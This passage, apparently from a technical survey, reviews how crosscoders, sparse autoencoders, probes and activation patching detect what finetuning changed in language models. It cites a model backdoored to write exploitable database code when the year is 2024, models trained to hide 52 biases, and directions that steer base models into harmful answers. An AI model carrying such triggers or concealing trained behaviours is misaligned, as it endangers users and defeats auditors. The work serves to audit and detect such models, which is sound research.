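Another option is to train an SAE on the activation differences. Kumar tested one on a 360-million-parameter model with a planted backdoor. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the model wrote database code that was open to attack. Kumar scored each latent on how well it picked out prompts with the trigger. A latent counted as active on at most the top 5 percent of samples, and 20 percent of samples had the trigger, so the highest possible score was 0.40. The difference SAE scored at or near 0.40 in every setting. At the main layer, the best latent in an L1 crosscoder scored 0.01 after one kind of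 finetuning and 0 after another.

The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. Even a latent active on a random 5 percent of samples would score about 0.08, and Kumar could pick the best of 30,720 latents. This suggests that the crosscoder had learned very little at that layer, not just that it had missed this concept. It had trained on only 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent. The difference SAE did learn from the same amount of data, which is a point in its favour. But Kumar didn't test BatchTopK, and Kassem and colleagues didn't test an L1 crosscoder, so neither study compares the two on planted changes.

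### Steering the base model

Kassem and colleagues also added the directions they recovered to the base models' activations. One base model correctly answered no when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it answered yes once they added the cake-baking direction. The Kansas direction made the base model accept the false claim about the vote. The misalignment directions made base models give harmful answers they didn't normally give.

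If a direction already produces the behaviour in the base model, finetuning may have activated that direction rather than created it. The crosscoder would then have a new latent for a concept the base model already had, and reporting that the base model lacked it would be a false absence. This seems plausible for harmful advice, which appears often in a base model's training text.

This is less clear for the false facts. The cake direction could be a mixture of things the base model already represents, such as cakes, high temperatures and expert advice. Steering would then show only that the base model's later layers can respond to the mixture. Its earlier layers might never produce it. For the cat preference, steering only made the base model's output more enthusiastic about animals in general, including dogs and elephants. Finetuning may have attached a broad direction to something more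 specific.

Steering strongly enough in almost any direction can disrupt a model, and Kassem and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions of the same length. However, in most organisms the highest-ranked latent controlled the behaviour and the other candidates had no systematic effect, so the results probably depend on the direction. A failure to steer the base model would have been weak evidence that the concept was absent, because the model might represent it in another direction.

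### Tool use learned by reinforcement learning

The same ambiguity affects a study of a more useful skill, calling software tools. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. They trained 36 dedicated feature crosscoders and 12 standard ones, then replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and tested the model on 100 new prompts.

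On average, reconstruction raised the share of prompts on which the trained model named a suitable tool from 19 to 50.1 percent, and the base model's share from 0 to 6.8 percent. These gains are unexpected because the reconstructions are imperfect copies of the models' activations. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoder helps by discarding irrelevant detail. Half of the training samples were tool-use examples, so the reconstructions may also have pushed both models towards using tools.

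In the dedicated feature crosscoders, the base model's gain can't have come from the trained model's exclusive latents, so it most likely came from the shared ones. If so, an auditor who examined only the exclusive latents would have missed part of the difference. But the base model never produced the exact tool-call format, and the exclusive latents that best separated tool use from ordinary text responded mainly to that format. Strengthening one of these latents in the trained model raised its success rate by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts.

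The base model gained 8.9 points on average with standard crosscoders and 6.1 with dedicated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Shportko and colleagues say that the test had too little power to settle the question. The comparison also confounds the architecture with the L1 penalty. All 36 dedicated crosscoders combined TopK selection with an L1 penalty on the shared latents, but only six of the 12 standard ones had an L1 penalty. Those six gave an average gain of 6.3 points, almost the same as the dedicated crosscoders, while the six without a penalty gave 11.5. This weakly suggests that the penalty explains the difference rather than the architecture, but six runs of each kind are too few to be sure.

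Shportko and colleagues measured how readily the model called tools under one fixed prompt. They didn't look for a prompt that would make the base model call tools, and they don't claim that reinforcement learning gave the model an ability it had completely lacked. A crosscoder with no exclusive latent for tool use would have missed a real change in behaviour, but it could have correctly represented the concept as shared by both models.

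### Planted changes and ordinary training

Tests with planted changes measure how often a method misses a real difference, but only for differences like the planted ones. Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that narrow finetuning leaves unusually strong traces, which they attribute to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, for instance, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. Adding even one unrelated text for every ten finetuning texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent usually failed to identify even the general topic. However, some models also learned the planted facts less firmly when the extra text was added.

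Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, did better on diluted data by looking for words that finetuning had made more likely across many texts. They also tried their method on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases and then to hide them. A single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. Some of the others appeared only with different texts. For example, a preference for colour words in Spanish answers showed up when the texts were Spanish or multilingual. A difference can therefore seem absent because the researcher ran the models on the wrong text.

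Results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, trained using several methods. Results from one training method often failed to carry over to another, and nobody knows which method is closest to how a future model would acquire a dangerous behaviour.

The method also affects whether a planted change is easier to find than an ordinary one. The Activation Difference Lens detects most narrow changes but finds little or no trace of ordinary chat training. BatchTopK crosscoders missed at least half of the planted changes in Kassem and colleagues' test but found hundreds of candidate differences between Gemma's base and chat models.

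## Checks that do not rely on the dictionary

No dictionary reconstructs a model's activations perfectly. The crosscoders that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen explained 81.7 percent of the variance, and the rest is reconstruction error. If a model has a concept but the dictionary has no latent for it, much of the concept's contribution can end up in that error, and an auditor who reads only the latents will miss it.

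A high share of explained variance is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured a rare concept. Suppose a concept contributes a tenth of an activation's length, on one token in 10,000. Its share of the total squared length is $0.1^2 \times 0.0001$, or one millionth, so a dictionary could explain 99.99 percent of the variance and still miss the concept entirely.

### What the reconstruction error contains

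In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error vector, $x - \hat{x}$, from the activation $x$. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the map accounted for between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

Missing concepts would make the dictionary's error linearly predictable from the activation $x$. If a concept's direction $d$ has length one and overlaps little with the others, the concept's strength in $x$ is about $d^\top x$. If the dictionary has no latent for that concept, the error contains about $(d^\top x)\,d$, which is a linear function of $x$. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, but the predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

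Two more results suggest that the predictable part of the error contains more of the missing concepts. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part hardly changed. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the other, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are small, so an auditor can't treat the unpredictable part as mere noise. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, Gemma 2 9B's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

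Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones, so a second, larger SAE is not an independent check. No later study appears to have repeated this breakdown of the error on newer models.

More recent work helps explain why total error is a poor guide to whether a particular concept has been preserved. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and sparsity but lose different information, so that one concept is easier to read from the first and another is easier to read from the second. On GPT-2 small, a training objective that also favored keeping linearly readable information reduced the loss of such information by about 11 percent without increasing reconstruction error. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) studied six SAEs on Gemma 3 1B and found almost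 no correlation (−0.11 to 0.03) between reconstruction error and two measures of how badly the latents' combined effects accounted for the model's behavior.

The error also depends on the text. Dorrell took SAEs trained on web text, ran them on other datasets, and found the clearest signs of missing structure in computer code. The latents involved responded to whitespace in code but to formatting or byte-level patterns in web text. An auditor should therefore measure the error on text where the concept ought to appear.

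### Patching chat activations into the base model's

Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference in behavior between Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models lies in the error. They ran both models on 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. They altered the base model's activation at the middle layer and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They then compared the next-token predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The unaltered base activation gives the full gap, and they measured how much of it each alteration closed.

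The two main alterations were

$$\hat{x}^{\text{chat}} + \left(x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{x}^{\text{base}} + \left(x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\right) .$$

The left-hand one combines the chat model's reconstruction with the base model's error, and the right-hand one does the reverse.

Using the chat reconstruction closed 59 percent of the gap over full answers and 78 percent over the first nine tokens (not counting the very first token of each answer). The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results. Using the chat error closed slightly more of the gap over full answers, but did more than twice as badly over the first nine tokens. The two full-answer shares add up to more than 100 percent because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so removing half of the difference closes about three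 quarters of the gap.

Both crosscoders therefore capture how the chat model opens an answer much better than how it continues. The opening matters because the gap between the models is more than three times as large per token there, but over a full answer, the error accounts for at least as much of that gap as the latents do. Chat training could therefore have introduced a concept that affects only the later part of an answer, even if a researcher finds no latent for it.

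The same method can test whether decoder norms identify the latents that matter. Minder and colleagues took 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, split each set in half by relative norm difference, and added one half at a time to the base activations. Over the first nine tokens, the top half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50 percent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 percent. The top half of the L1 latents did about as well as the bottom half or worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK's.

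False absences would explain the L1 result. Suppose a concept contributes 1.5 in both models, but L1 training has split it into twin latents and the chat twin contributes 1.0. The base activation already has the correct value of 1.5, so adding the chat twin raises it to 2.5. The contrast with BatchTopK may come partly from the test's design, though. All the L1 latents scored at least 0.9, while most of the BatchTopK latents scored lower, so the BatchTopK ranking covered a wider range of scores.

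In one version of the experiment that needed no dictionary, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on the template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This closed as much of the gap as the better half of the latents did, or slightly more.

All these figures are averages over ordinary conversations. A concept that matters in one conversation out of a thousand would barely change them, so an auditor looking for a rare concept has to run the test on prompts that should evoke it.

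### Carrying a direction into another model

Activations from one developer's model can't directly replace those in another's, because the models use different coordinates. For their exclusivity score, Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore translate each latent's direction with a linear map, which they train separately from the crosscoder.

One model is steered with the original direction and the other with the translated one, at eleven strengths from 0 to 10, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 then rates how similarly the two models behave, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the behavior did not carry over to the other model.

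Latents from the reserved parts of the dedicated feature crosscoder tended to score 5, while many latents from the standard crosscoder scored 1. The latents for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and for American exceptionalism both scored 5. In a separate test on 30 prompts, each of these two latents had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

A score of 5 can also mean that the map failed. One latent made Llama describe floating islands and an island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until the text became incoherent. The judge rated the two behaviors as completely different, so the latent got the highest exclusivity score. But Qwen surely has some representation of islands, and one would expect garbled text from a direction that corresponds to nothing in the model. The judge had instructions to ignore gibberish,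 but Qwen's text had no topic that could match Llama's.

Qwen produced similar phrases about "the user" in other published examples, including one that the judge rated as fully shared. The formula for translating directions may be partly responsible. It multiplies the direction by a matrix and then adds the map's constant offset, which pushes every translated direction the same way. The offset belongs in a map between activations, but a direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset should cancel.

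The map is probably also least accurate for rare concepts, because it is trained to minimize average error, which rare concepts hardly affect. Jiralerspong and Bricken say the score is limited by the quality of the map, the choice of prompts, the judge's ability to notice subtle similarities, and a filter that removes latents without a clear effect in the model they come from. They checked 25 of the judge's ratings by hand.

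A successful transfer is much better evidence than a failed one. Llama's "sycophantic" direction had no close match among the crosscoder's latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken translated it through the crosscoder instead of the linear map, by averaging the Qwen directions of the ten best-matching shared latents. Adding the averaged direction made Qwen sycophantic too, so Qwen could respond to a concept that had no latent of its own.

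### What a probe can show

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records the activations at one layer, and fits a weighted sum of their entries that separates the two groups. The usual score is AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. A probe that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

A probe can fail simply because the researcher had too few examples. Suppose that activations in both groups vary randomly by the same amount in each of 2,304 dimensions, and that the concept shifts the average along one direction. A simple probe can use the difference between the two groups' averages as its direction. Its typical AUC on new texts is then:

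| Training examples in each group | Concept shifts the average by 1 standard deviation | Concept shifts the average by 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.76 | 0.98 |

With 20 examples in each group, the weaker concept is almost indistinguishable from no concept. The test set adds further uncertainty. With 50 test texts in each group, a probe performing at chance would score between about 0.39 and 0.61 on 95 percent of test sets. The figures for a real model would differ because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and because a well-chosen penalty can reduce the number of examples needed.

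A probe at the wrong layer or token can also fail even though the model represents the concept elsewhere. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the evaluation with 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used only the last token of each text, and ordinary probes worked best at layer 20. A linear probe may miss a concept that the model stores nonlinearly, so they also tried decision trees, nearest neighbors and small neural networks.

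No list of probes is complete. If activations could take only a finite number of values, one could calculate the best possible rule for reading a concept from them. But activations are continuous, and *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) points out that continuous inputs need a separate analysis before anyone can treat a failed probe as a loss of information.

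Kantamneni and colleagues built each SAE probe by training a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two groups of examples. They then compared a researcher who had only ordinary probes with one who could also choose SAE probes. The second researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and scored slightly lower on average than the first. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were scarce, as they usually are for an auditor looking for something rare.

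A probe trained on all of a dictionary's latents together can help show whether the dictionary lost information or spread it over many latents. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, an ordinary probe recognized strands, a common element of those structures, with an F1 score of 0.82. The best single latent scored 0.51. A probe trained on all the latents recovered about 97 percent of the ordinary probe's performance in one part of the network and about 82 percent in another. The dictionary kept nearly all the information in the first part, though spread over many latents, and lost more of it in the second. Training the same probe on the reconstruction error would show whether the lost information was there.

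Two other comparisons found similar gaps between probes and dictionaries. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the validation tests for that task. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained probes for the 4,096 most common concepts in their synthetic benchmark. The probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The true concepts in that benchmark are known, so labeling mistakes can't explain the gap.

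A latent that matches a concept is not strong evidence on its own. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs with core parts frozen at random values still did well when a classifier could choose the most useful latents.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the concept. The researcher trains the probe to detect the concept, but the model's later layers are fixed and may not respond to the same direction. Deshpande's SAEs kept more readable information than ordinary ones, yet GPT-2 did worse with their reconstructions at choosing the right name to complete a sentence. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. A probe for harmful requests, for example, might only recognize words about weapons.

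### Refusal in base models

Some base models refuse harmful requests, although many researchers had assumed that models learn to do so only during chat training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90 percent. Both refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

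The researchers then looked for the representation behind these refusals by subtracting a model's average activation on 32 harmless instructions from its average on 32 harmful ones, which gave a "refusal direction." Adding this direction to the activations of the Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B base models made them refuse more than 88 percent of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. Removing it at every layer and token almost eliminated their refusals. These base models therefore already had a refusal direction and relied on it to refuse, and chat training strengthened this existing mechanism.

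The BatchTopK crosscoder for the smaller Gemma 2 2B has several chat-only latents for refusing particular kinds of request. Chat training may well have introduced these refusal triggers or moved them onto the template tokens. But taking the latents as proof that the base model couldn't represent refusal would probably be the same mistake.

The results for the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, were harder to interpret. Meta trained it mostly on web text from before ChatGPT's release, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Adding a refusal direction made it refuse more, but removing the direction did not stop its refusals. The model may use more than one direction for refusal, which is a good reason not to treat a failed removal as evidence that a concept is absent.

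Commenters objected that Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 may not be pure base models. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data, and Qwen's developers had trained at least the next version partly on synthetic text and instructions. ChatGPT answers could also have ended up in the training data. This objection is about where the refusals came from, not whether the models have the concept.

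Refusal rates depended heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public dataset, refused 13 percent of harmful requests with a plain prompt. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though often by saying it didn't understand or couldn't help. The official chat template often breaks Gemma's base model, so the researchers had to modify the template before they could measure refusals.

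### Which check tests which claim

The table matches each check to one of the four meanings of absence, starting with the check that tests the model itself most directly.

| Check | Claim it can test | Result that counts against absence | Why the opposite result is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a direction from the base model | The model doesn't use the concept | The related behavior disappears | The model may use other directions too |
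| Train a probe on the base model | The concept can't be read from the activations | The probe works on new texts | Too few examples, or the wrong layer, token or type of probe |
| Translate a latent's direction into the other model | A near-zero direction means that the other model has no counterpart | The other model's behavior changes in the same way | The map may be poor |
| Patch chat-only latents into the base activations | A near-zero base direction marks a real difference | Adding the latents doesn't make the output more like the chat model's | Latents can help even if the base model has a weaker version of the concept |
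| Examine the reconstruction error | No matching latent means no concept | A probe finds the concept in the error | Other latents may have absorbed the concept |

Removing a direction comes first because a success is evidence that the model uses the concept at that layer, and therefore that its activations there contain it. Adding a direction is weaker evidence because the model might never produce that direction on its own.

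Removal and probing start from examples of a concept, so they work even when the dictionary has no latent for it, but somebody has to think of the concept first. Translation and patching start from latents and can reveal differences nobody had thought of, but they can't test for a concept the dictionary missed.
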